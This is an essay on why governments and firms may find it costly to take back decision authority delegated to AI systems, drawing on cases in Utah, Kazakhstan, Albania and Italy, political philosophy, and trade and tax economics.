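# Competitive Pressure and the Collective Withdrawal of Authority from AI

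## Authority given to AI and the right to take it back

Governments and companies have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions that people used to make. *Delegated authority* is power that a public or private body has given an AI system to make or carry out decisions. *Withdrawal*, or revocation, means returning that power to people or to a procedure without AI. The body may well keep the legal right to withdraw, but using that right can become ruinous, for example when a rival keeps using AI and gains from everyone else's restraint.

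### What bodies have actually handed over

In January 2026 the US state of Utah began letting an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this was the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system could legally take part in such decisions. A doctor must still write the first prescription, but a patient who wants a refill confirms their identity on a Doctronic website and answers a chatbot's questions. The system looks the prescription up in a national pharmacy database and, if it finds no problem, renews it and sends it to a local pharmacy. It can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription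 Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum.

It is less clear how much the system decides by itself. The plan was for physicians to check its output for the first 250 patients. Later in 2026, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* reported that the programme was still in an initial phase, with doctors reviewing every refill order, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

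The state's power to stop is much clearer. Utah waives certain professional rules for Doctronic, and section 10 of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the Office or the company end the waiver at any time, for any reason, within its 12-month term. Once notice arrives, the ordinary rules apply to the company again. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board have asked for a halt, in a letter that KSL dates to March and Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) to April. State officials replied that they had statutory authority to continue, and did so. The right to withdraw therefore belonged to different people from those who wanted it used, a distinction that is lost when someone says "the state" can take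 a decision back.

The company case comes from Kazakhstan, where the state-owned sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system named SKAI a voting seat on its board of directors in October 2025. SKAI analyses material including regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). About two weeks after the appointment, the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired the first meeting in which SKAI took part as a voting member, to review the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (the fund's notice of the meeting is *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025). SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions, as Marabai (2025) reported for Euronews in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine*. One vote gives SKAI only a share in the board's decisions,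 but that is more authority than an adviser has.

Albania is the best-known example, but also the weakest. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar named Diella as a member of his cabinet and claimed to have taken public tenders out of ministers' hands for good (quoted in MercoPress, 2025). Rama has also said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions (quoted in El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, 2026). A year after the appointment, reporters at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what role Diella had in tenders. The head of the public procurement agency told them that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished drafting its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta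 en un escándalo* (2026), which reports those findings, adds that the government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions and that the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

It is uncertain when the system will start work. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated page from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as the autumn of the following year. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), dated 7 October 2026, gives it only as "within the autumn". Either way, Albania had an AI minister for a year before it had an AI system deciding tenders. In that time the minister had a title but very little delegated authority that anyone could have withdrawn.

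### Why it matters that someone can take it back

Section 10 of the Utah agreement is a clear case of *legal revocability*, because the law allows the state to withdraw the authority. *Practical revocability* is a further condition, which holds when those who withdraw authority can bear the consequences. Utah probably has this too, for now. If the state ended the pilot tomorrow, patients would renew their prescriptions as they did in 2025, and the doctors who handled renewals then are still practising. But clinics could later cut staff on the assumption that software would handle refills. Section 10 would still allow the state to end the pilot, but that right would be much less useful because the consequences of ending it would be harder to bear.

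Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, a conceptual paper on catastrophic risk. They argue that delegation alone does not mean humans have lost control, as long as people keep effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A legal right to withdraw provides at most the first of these.

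The classic argument for being able to take authority back, even from a system that decides well, is John Locke's. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that a legislature holds its power in trust. The people grant it for certain ends, and when they find the legislature acting against those ends, the power returns to them, to place wherever they think safest. Locke also held that a legislature cannot transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated that power to it.

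Applying this to AI goes beyond Locke. A trustee owes duties and can be held to account for breaking them, and on any ordinary view neither is true of an AI system. So the trust must stay with the officials who delegated the authority, and they can honour it only if they are able to take that authority back. The comparison is limited, though, because Locke's people reclaim their power when someone has betrayed the trust, whereas Utah needs no reason to reclaim its power.

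Locke also had to explain how a government binds people who never promised it anything. He answered that anyone who enjoys a government's protection, even by travelling on its highways, tacitly consents to obey it, and that someone who has consented only tacitly may leave. David Hume thought this absurd. He argued in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant doesn't freely choose to stay, because he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared this to claiming that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, when others carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning.

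A government can, without any bad intent, put AI systems in charge of ports, benefits or bank supervision, and the next generation inherits an arrangement it did not choose. The law permits that generation to take the authority back, but if doing so would ruin the country, it is unclear whether this permission amounts to a right.

Hume's argument gives less support here than it seems to. He argued against consent as the basis of authority, but he still thought people should obey governments, whether or not they had agreed to, because society could not survive otherwise. A follower of Hume could therefore grant that the passenger never consented and still maintain that the captain should steer because somebody has to. On that view, whether delegation to AI is justified depends on whether it does good. This seems right as far as it goes, but someone still has to judge whether it does good,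 and a population that would suffer too much by acting on its own verdict is in a poor position to judge.

### Is a costly exit still an exit?

One reply is that people can still have a choice when one of the options would hurt them badly. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man who throws his goods overboard for fear that the ship will sink does so very willingly, and could refuse. People often accept losses to leave jobs, marriages and treaties, and nobody concludes that they had no right to leave. Locke thought that a people without an earthly judge could, as a last resort, make an "appeal to heaven", by which he meant taking up arms, and he did not think that the harm done by a revolution cancelled the right to one. On this reasoning, a country with a revocation clause and a frightening economic forecast still has its full right to revoke, and merely dislikes the consequences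 of using it.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes freedom from voluntariness, which this reply treats as the same. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) she argues that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She imagines a woman who lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody stops the woman from leaving, and she would like to go, but she knows that she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily. A second woman lives behind an electrified fence in a city that has everything she wants. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to go.

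A legal right to withdraw authority from AI therefore doesn't establish that a country keeps its AI systems voluntarily. That depends on why it keeps them. If it keeps them because it likes the results, it does so voluntarily, however harmful withdrawal would be. If it would rather take the decisions back and holds off only because withdrawal would ruin it, it keeps them involuntarily, like a resident of the desert city, even though its law allows withdrawal.

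Olsaretti judges whether an option is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, not by the chooser's tastes. By that standard, slightly slower growth would hardly make withdrawal unacceptable, but mass unemployment or defeat in war would. Hobbes's point therefore holds when the losses from withdrawal are small and fails when they are very large. Where a real case falls depends on the size of the losses, which philosophy can't determine. The test is also harder to apply to a country, because a country is not one chooser, and a loss that the nation as a whole could absorb may fall almost entirely on one port town.

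Rivals who keep their AI systems are usually doing nothing wrong, which raises another objection. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people's actions make my choice involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. If so, a country that keeps its AI systems because it fears law-abiding competitors does so voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects this view, and I think the desert city shows why. Nobody wronged the woman by putting a desert there, but she still has nowhere to go, so a person can lack a decent alternative even when no one has behaved badly.

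### Three obstacles to withdrawal

Even without pressure from rivals, people may be unable to take authority back from an AI system. The system may be impossible to stop, for instance because it runs in many places at once, or people may no longer be able to do the work themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this loss of skill could begin before machines take over a task. Once firms and workers expect the takeover, they have less reason to invest in the human skill, and the falling investment makes the takeover more likely.

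Competition is the remaining obstacle to taking authority back. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall well behind firms that cede substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They expect the same pressure in government and culture, where those who resist it are eventually replaced by those who do not. This prediction is based on incentives, not measurements, and it concerns institutions deciding how much authority to hand over. Institutions that want to take authority back should face similar pressure, but that is an inference, and the pressure could be weaker or stronger in their case.

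Competition is one of several obstacles to withdrawing authority from AI. A system may also be impossible to stop, or people may have lost the skills to do its work. Those two obstacles would remain even if every rival withdrew on the same day, but the competitive obstacle would disappear, because it exists only while rivals keep their systems in charge. The subject here is the competitive obstacle, which arises in *unilateral withdrawal*, when one country or firm withdraws and its rivals do not. In *coordinated withdrawal*, several rivals withdraw together under agreed terms, and the obstacle disappears if all of them keep to the terms.

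### Withdrawal, pacing and what each side stands to lose

Withdrawal differs from *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. Utah could cancel its pilot without delaying any laboratory's next model, and Doctronic's system would keep renewing prescriptions if every laboratory stopped training. Withdrawal also causes an immediate loss, because the state gives up a working service, whereas a laboratory that slows down gives up AI it has not yet built.

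Delaying an AI model and taking back authority from AI both involve holding back while others press on, so evidence about one is some evidence about the other. It is weaker evidence than it may look, since we cannot infer from what happened to a company that delayed a model what would happen to a ministry that put officials back in charge of tenders.

Five quantities largely determine how hard withdrawal is. Suppose two neighbouring countries have ports that compete for the same ships, and each has an AI system in charge of customs clearance. The *direct cost* is what a country loses by giving up its system even if the neighbour does the same, such as through slower clearance and a larger payroll. The *competitive penalty* is what it also loses if the neighbour keeps its system and shipping lines move their business there. The *rival's gain* is what the neighbour gains by keeping its system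 after the other country has withdrawn. This gain need not equal the penalty, since some ships may go to a port in a third country and some cargo may never sail.

The other two quantities are the reasons a country might want to withdraw. *Harm at home* is the damage that the country's own system does to its people, for example by seizing goods from honest traders. Withdrawal ends this harm. *Harm spilling over from abroad* is the damage that the neighbour's system does across the border, for example by clearing a dangerous consignment that then arrives by road. A country that withdraws alone suffers the competitive penalty and is still exposed to harm from its neighbour's system.

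## How markets penalise a country that withdraws alone

The two neighbouring ports compete because shipping lines can choose between them. Buyers of steel, insurance and software can likewise choose between suppliers in different countries, so a government that takes decisions back from AI across its whole economy may lose much more than the AI systems. The loss builds up in stages, as the example of an imaginary manufacturer shows.

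### From a company's costs to a government's retreat

Suppose a company makes pumps and sells them at home and abroad. Each pump costs 100 to make when managers decide what to order and how to schedule the factory, and 80 when an AI system does. Foreign makers have the same technology and costs, and competition has pushed the price down to 90. Using the AI system, the company sells a million pumps a year and earns 10 million.

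Its government then requires firms to put people back in charge of such decisions, and the cost returns to 100. The company can't raise its price, because customers would buy the same pump from a foreign maker at 90, so it loses 10 on every pump it sells. If it cuts production to limit its losses, those orders go abroad. Foreign makers earn 10 on each order the company loses, which is the rival's gain in this example.

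Investment moves next, because an owner choosing where to build a new factory would earn 10 per pump in one country and lose 10 in the other. Once the company shrinks, the treasury collects less tax on its profits and its workers' wages, and pays out more in unemployment benefit. Ministers may still think people should make these decisions, but they have an election to fight and a budget to balance, so they allow the AI systems back.

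None of this happens if every country withdraws together. Every maker's cost is then 100, and if they all keep the same margin, the price rises to 110.

| | Company's cost per pump | Market price | Profit per pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every maker uses AI | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Only this country withdraws | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Every country withdraws | 100 | 110 | 10 |

When every country withdraws, buyers pay 20 more for a pump and probably buy fewer. This is the direct cost of doing without AI. When one country withdraws alone, its buyers pay no more than before because they can import pumps at 90. The loss falls on the company's owners and workers and on the treasury. A few thousand people who lost their jobs can see which policy hurt them more easily than millions of buyers can see why the price of pumps rose. Withdrawing alone is therefore likely to be politically harder as well as more expensive.

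### What slows the decline, and who escapes it

A real company in this position would probably decline slowly rather than collapse at once. If 25 of the 100 pays for a factory that already exists, making one more pump costs only 75 and brings in 90, so the company does better to keep producing until the factory wears out. But nobody would build a new factory, because each pump would contribute only 15 towards the 25 per pump that the factory costs. Investment therefore stops long before production does, and a government that checked output and employment a year after withdrawing might see very little wrong.

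The size of the cost gap matters too. If people could run the factory at a cost of 88 per pump, the company would earn 2 per pump instead of 10. Its owners would dislike that, but the company could survive. Withdrawal drives a company out of business only if its cost without AI is higher than the price its rivals set. So the penalty depends on how much money AI saves and on how many rivals have adopted it and passed the savings on to their customers.

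Many organisations have no foreign rivals. A city's water company, for example, will not lose households to a water company in another country. If it puts engineers back in charge of its network, every household's bill goes up. But a local pump maker that competes with foreign firms also pays a water bill. Exporters can therefore still lose some orders under a rule that covers only services without foreign rivals, though far fewer than under a rule that covers exporters directly.

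Paul Krugman, an economist, raised a more general objection to this kind of reasoning in "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession" (1994). He argued that countries do not compete in the way companies do, and that a country's standard of living depends mostly on its own productivity. A company that can't cover its costs closes, whereas a country goes on trading on worse terms. If many of a country's exporters lose orders at once, demand for its currency falls and the currency loses value. A fall of 10 per cent would make a foreign price of 90 worth 100 in the country's own money, and the pump maker would break even again. People would pay more for imports and be poorer, but most of them would keep their jobs. (Italy could not adjust like this, because it shares the euro.)

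If Krugman is right, an economy that gives up a useful technology is hurt mostly by the direct loss of productivity. The competitive penalty would then be smaller than the pump maker's case suggests, and an agreement with rivals would save the country less than its supporters hope. The argument is weaker for industries that are hard to rebuild. A falling currency makes exports cheaper, but engineers and suppliers who have already moved away may not come back. The argument also barely covers capital, which can leave a country faster than wages and prices adjust.

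### Why governments rarely test the penalty

Governments can usually foresee this chain of events, so many policies that would trigger it never reach a vote. The political scientist Charles Lindblom built a theory of democracy on this observation in "The Market as Prison" (1982). *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) illustrates the point with the minimum wage. Some voters would like the government to double the minimum wage overnight, but no political party would do this because employers would cut jobs and investors would move their money elsewhere.

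Lindblom argues that a market runs on inducement. A government can order people to pay taxes, but it cannot order them to open a factory or hire another hundred workers, so it has to make these things worth their while. When a reform makes them less worthwhile, unemployment and a sluggish economy follow automatically, without anyone conspiring or even wanting to punish the government. This still threatens the government because, as Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* puts it, "A government falls when unemployment is high." Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, although he also observed that democracies have only ever arisen alongside markets.

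A parliament's legal right to withdraw authority from AI could go unused for decades because governments fear that markets would punish its use. This reluctance also makes the penalty hard to measure. If governments avoid the withdrawals they expect to be ruinous, researchers will mostly observe those with small penalties, and withdrawal will look less damaging than it is. Governments might also overestimate the penalty and avoid withdrawals that markets would not have punished.

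Lindblom's own work gives some reason to suspect the second error. He thought that the market constrains companies less than people suppose, and that executives make many far-reaching decisions that neither competition nor consumers force on them. If so, companies choose to impose some of the punishment, and a government can bargain with them over it. Even on Farrelly's account, the market represses change without stopping it altogether.

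### When a government keeps room to act

Marxist and neoclassical theorists had both claimed that under capitalism every government must protect the essential interests of those who own productive wealth, whoever wins the election. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined this claim with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is false once a policy is in place. With a suitable set of taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But they found that the claim can be true before a policy takes effect, because some policies that redistribute income without reducing investment once in force do reduce it while investors are expecting them.

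A simple tax shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a government taxes only the profits that owners do not reinvest, at 40 per cent. An owner with 100 of profit can take it out, pay 40 in tax and spend 60. Or she can invest the whole 100 untaxed, receive 110 a year later, pay 44 and spend 66. She gets 10 per cent more by waiting, the same as she would with no tax, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less. But if she expects the rate to rise to 50 per cent next year, investing would leave her only 55 to spend, so she takes the 60 now.

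In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) later asked whether open borders remove this freedom. They found that capital's ability to leave tightens the limits on taxing it only when investors expect taxes to rise. While taxes are stable, a government with the right tax instruments can collect substantial revenue from uninvested profits without affecting investment, whether or not capital can leave.

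Their results do not carry over directly to AI. A tax on uninvested profits leaves the return on a new factory unchanged, whereas withdrawal makes the factory less productive. The pump maker loses 10 on each pump even before tax. The government could keep it in business with a transfer of 20 per pump, which would restore its profit of 10 and let it keep its orders, at a cost of 20 million a year. Taxpayers would then visibly bear the cost of withdrawal. The transfer might also break trade law, since World Trade Organization rules forbid subsidies that depend on exporting and allow other countries to impose duties against some other subsidies.

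The finding about anticipation does carry over. Investors who expect a government to withdraw authority from AI next year have a reason to hold back this year, while the AI systems are still running. A long notice period gives companies time to retrain staff, but it also gives investors time to leave. If investors think a withdrawal is likely enough, they may hold back even if it never happens. A threat that returns at every election therefore deters more investment in this way than a rule that everyone expects to last.

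Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested how far investors constrain governments, using data from 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. He found that governments cut the corporate tax burden when business investment was low. During economic crises they cut it further and reduced personal income taxes as well. But the effect was fairly small, and governments of different kinds responded differently, so he concluded that they have choices. Many of these countries still controlled the movement of capital for much of the period, so the constraint may be tighter now. Taxes are also easier to adjust than the use of AI, because a government can trim a tax rate by a point or two, while taking decisions back from machines often means reorganising a whole workplace.

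### Why firms that keep people in charge may lose anyway

Companies could face much the same pressure without any government policy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors would therefore put their money into businesses that can expand in this way.

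Part of the advantage comes from law rather than technology. Employers pay social security contributions for their staff and must follow rules on minimum wages and safety, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs, so some of the 20 that the pump maker saves may be tax it no longer pays. A government could reduce that part of the gap by taxing wages less, without changing its rules on AI. If payroll taxes made up 8 of the 100, abolishing them would cut the cost of a pump made under human management to 92. The maker would still lose 2 per pump at the market price, but that is much easier to cover than a loss of 10.

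Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that gain from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. If they are right, political resistance to withdrawal would begin before any orders moved abroad and would come from the country's most successful firms. That would make it harder for a government to decide calmly and compensate the losers afterwards.

This argument depends on AI decisions being better. A firm that hands its purchasing to a bad system should lose customers to one that kept its human buyers. People can also misjudge this for some time, because the savings from delegating show up in this quarter's accounts and the mistakes may not. Some evidence on this for early systems comes from Italy, where a regulator cut off a popular AI tool with almost no warning.

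### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Italians regained access in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so for a few weeks Italy was in something like the position of a country that withdraws alone. The ban took away a tool that people had been using to help with their own decisions. It did not take authority away from an AI system or slow the development of AI.

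*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It compared how their activity changed when the ban began, and reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an ordinary day such a user had about a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release, and the ban lowered that chance by about 1.2 percentage points. There was no statistically significant change in the same users' total activity or in two broader measures of their output. Users who listed no organisation showed no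 significant change on any measure. The researchers suspected that the dip came from the time people spent getting around the ban, since Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and used the anonymity network Tor more.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study that has since replaced that paper, reaches a different conclusion. It uses data on more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries, and compares the four working days after the ban with the same four days of the week before. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more. They were about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two business days, and the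 quality of their work rose. The effect shrank over the following days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the chatbot had been slowing beginners down because its code was often wrong and they might not notice. They cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and people who read the wrong answers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. On this account, beginners gained from the ban because they stopped relying on a tool they couldn't check. For them, the saving from using AI, the 20 in the pump example, would have been negative. However, this explanation concerns a 2023 chatbot, and later systems write much better code.

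Investors seem to have been more worried than the programmers' output would justify. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared Italian companies whose work was more exposed to the technology with companies that were less exposed. During the ban, the share prices of the more exposed companies did roughly 9 per cent worse. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, including lost orders that no one could observe in April 2023. But 9 per cent is a huge loss for a ban that lasted a few weeks. Either investors feared a much longer or wider ban, or something else was also lowering those companies' share prices. If investors feared a longer or wider ban, the figure reflects the fear of a penalty, which fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's point that a policy does damage merely by being expected.

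Even a perfect study of the ban would show little about withdrawing authority from AI. ChatGPT made no decisions for Italian companies, so nobody had to rebuild a department or find staff who still knew how to do a job by hand. Programmers in Italy could still use close substitutes such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Many people also evaded the ban.

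The ban was also far too short to show the competitive penalty, which consists mainly of lost orders and lost investment that take months or years to appear. Foreign customers do not change suppliers, and owners do not move factories, because Italian programmers have lost a chatbot for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured something closer to the direct loss from doing without one tool for a few days, and it was small.

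### When a policy drives business abroad

Sweden's tax on share trading, though unrelated to AI, shows the whole chain more clearly. From 1984 Sweden charged a tax of 1 per cent on the purchase and sale of a share together, and in 1986 it doubled the rate. Traders could avoid the tax by using a broker outside Sweden. After the rate doubled, about 60 per cent of trading in the eleven most heavily traded Swedish shares moved to London (Umlauf 1993, *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market*). The government halved the tax at the start of 1991 and abolished it at the end of that year.

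The sequence closely resembles the pump maker's. A national rule raised the cost of doing business at home, customers moved to a rival that had no such rule, and the government dropped the rule. But share trading is about as mobile as a business can be, since moving it to London takes a phone call. A pump factory or a hospital would move far more slowly, if at all. Sweden was also reforming its whole tax system in those years, and a centre-right government took office in October 1991, so trade moving abroad may not be the only reason the tax ended.

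Sweden's tax was also easy to escape because it applied to the services of Swedish brokers. Britain's stamp duty applies to the transfer of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer lives and whichever broker arranges the deal. Someone who wanted to own a British share had to pay the duty or find a different kind of asset, so traders had much less reason to move their business abroad. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) attributes much of the difference between the two countries' experiences to the design of their taxes.

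A government that withdraws authority from AI also has to choose whether its rule covers companies based in the country or companies that sell there. Suppose it rules that no insurer based in the country may let an AI system reject claims. Insurers abroad can then undercut the domestic ones, as London undercut Stockholm. If the rule instead covers every insurer that sells policies to the country's residents, foreign insurers have to employ people to review claims too. Premiums rise, but domestic insurers don't lose their home market. They may still lose business in other countries. This approach is also hard to apply to goods like pumps, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a pump whether an AI system scheduled its production.

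### Races to the bottom and the California effect

A *race to the bottom* is a process in which governments loosen rules or cut taxes one after another, each afraid of losing business to the others. If such races were common and severe, a country that acted alone in withdrawing authority from AI could expect competition from its neighbours to force it to reverse course.

Economic theory predicts a particularly severe race to cut taxes on capital. Gordon (1990) argues in *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies?* that a small open economy should not tax capital based on where it is invested, because the capital can move elsewhere. The country could instead tax its residents on their worldwide capital income, but they can easily hide foreign earnings. By this reasoning, a small country has no workable tax on capital.

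Rich countries cut their headline corporate tax rates from an average of 45 per cent in 1981 to 34 per cent in 1998, but they also scrapped many of the credits and exemptions that had let companies pay less than the headline rate. Scholars disagree about whether competition between countries reduced corporate tax revenue. Wallerstein and Przeworski thought the growing mobility of capital was not a compelling explanation for the cuts. Governments felt pressure to lower their rates, but none was forced to cut them to zero.

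Environmental rules are a closer comparison, because they raise a factory's costs much as withdrawing AI would. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that strict rules had done much harm to American industry's competitiveness. One reason was that complying with the rules was a small part of most companies' costs. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, later found that earlier work had understated the effect, and that the industries whose pollution costs rose most saw the largest increases in net imports. The two findings are compatible. A rule that adds 2 per cent to costs may drive away very little business, but that is weak evidence that a rule adding 25 per cent, as withdrawal does for the pump maker, would do little harm.

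Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect* in *Trading Up* (1995). California set tougher limits on car exhaust than other states, and carmakers met them to keep selling there. Once they had designed the cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and other states adopted California's rules. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar pattern for the European Union. She argued that it depends on several conditions, including a large market that companies are unwilling to leave and products that are expensive to make in separate versions.

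Withdrawal of AI authority only partly meets these conditions. A large economy could insist that people decide on loans or medical treatment for its residents, and foreign banks would probably comply to keep their customers there. But a bank can easily have people review loans in one country while software decides them everywhere else, so it has no particular reason to use human review in other countries. California's limits applied to the car itself, which is costly to build in two versions, whereas a company can much more easily follow a rule about who makes its decisions in one place only. A small country could not impose such a rule on foreign companies.

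### How large the penalty is in 2026

The pump example assumes that AI cuts costs by a fifth and that foreign makers have already passed much of the saving on to buyers. Neither assumption seems to hold yet for most industries. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026, cover the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is fast growth, but almost four firms in five still do not report using AI, and many of the others presumably use it to draft emails, not to make decisions.

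This matters because rivals determine the price. If most pump makers still have people in charge, the price will be above 100, and a company that puts its managers back in charge can still make a profit, though a smaller one than it made with AI. However, the survey counts firms, not sales. If large exporters adopt AI sooner than small local businesses, as seems likely, the price in some international markets may already be falling even though the average firm has barely begun to use it.

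Software, one of the industries that have adopted AI most eagerly, gives some idea of how much AI saves. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

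Programming might make up a tenth of the costs of a company that sells something other than software. If AI allows the same programmers to produce 30 per cent more releases, each release costs about 23 per cent less, which saves the company about 2.3 per cent of its total costs. Giving up AI would then raise its costs by a little over 2 per cent. That is similar to the burden of many environmental rules, which have driven away fairly little business. This rough estimate probably overstates the saving on programming, because it treats every extra release as worth as much as the earlier ones, and download figures suggest the extra releases are worth less. But it leaves out whatever AI saves in the rest of the company.

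The average probably hides large differences. A software company spends most of its money on programmers, so the same 30 per cent gain could cut its costs by more than a tenth, and its customers can quickly switch to a foreign supplier. It is much more exposed than a pump maker or a water company. These figures also describe people who use AI tools but still make the decisions themselves. Nobody has yet measured what a company saves by letting an AI system decide on its own, or what it loses by taking that authority back, so the evidence on tools can only suggest the order of magnitude.

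The penalty is also likely to grow even if no government acts. As more rivals adopt AI and learn to turn extra code into products that people want, the price falls towards the cost of production with AI. A country that puts people back in charge while the price is still above 100 gives up some profit, but if it does so after rivals have brought the price down to 90, it loses the industry.

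## How rivalry between states makes withdrawal dangerous

Krugman's objection that countries do not compete the way companies do applies to living standards. In the same essay he acknowledged that countries also compete for status and power, where one country's rise lowers another's standing. A government with a hostile neighbour therefore has to consider how withdrawing authority from AI would affect its security as well as its exports.

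### Richer and weaker

Suppose two hostile neighbours each have an economy of 100. One withdraws authority from AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other keeps its systems and grows by 5 per cent. The slower economy is about 75 per cent of the size of the faster one after ten years, and about 56 per cent after twenty. Its output has still risen from 100 to 149 over the twenty years, so its people are much better off. But if both countries spend 2 per cent of output on their armed forces, the slower one now has a defence budget of 3 against its neighbour's 5.3. An army's strength depends on the army it may have to fight, so the slower country can be militarily weaker than it was at the start, even though it is richer.

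These growth rates are only illustrative, since nobody has estimated how much growth a country would lose by withdrawing. The example also assumes that withdrawal slows growth every year. If it made the economy 2 per cent smaller once and left growth unchanged, the country would fall to 98 per cent of its neighbour's size and stay there, which would hardly alter the balance of power. A widening gap is more likely if AI speeds up the discovery of new products and methods than if it mainly makes existing work cheaper.

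Political scientists disagree about how much relative size matters. Joseph Grieco argued in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) that states may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if the partner would gain more, because a partner can become an enemy. Robert Powell argued in "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory" (1991) that this worry depends on whether any state could gain by using force. If war would bring more losses than gains, a neighbour's faster growth is not a threat. Denmark, for example, has little reason to fear Sweden's growth. So the security part of the competitive penalty is close to zero for some pairs of countries, but for others it could outweigh everything else.

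### Competition between societies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a theory of how such threats shape societies, which he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. In a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, any way of living needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so it has to withstand economic competition, and for most of history it also had to survive neighbours who might attack. Groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

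Governments usually adapt before they suffer a defeat. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Leaders imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and change course before they do. Similarly, in Lindblom's account of markets, governments avoid policies for which they expect to be punished.

If delegating decisions to AI makes a society richer or stronger, the theory implies that societies which take those decisions back will lose ground until they reverse course. But the theory concerns whole societies over long periods. Dafoe observes that scholars who study daily decisions tend to find people making free choices, while those who study centuries find patterns that nobody chose, and he thinks both can be right. Local causes can shape short-term events while a larger force sets the long-term trend. A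 country could therefore keep AI out of its courts for thirty years without refuting the theory.

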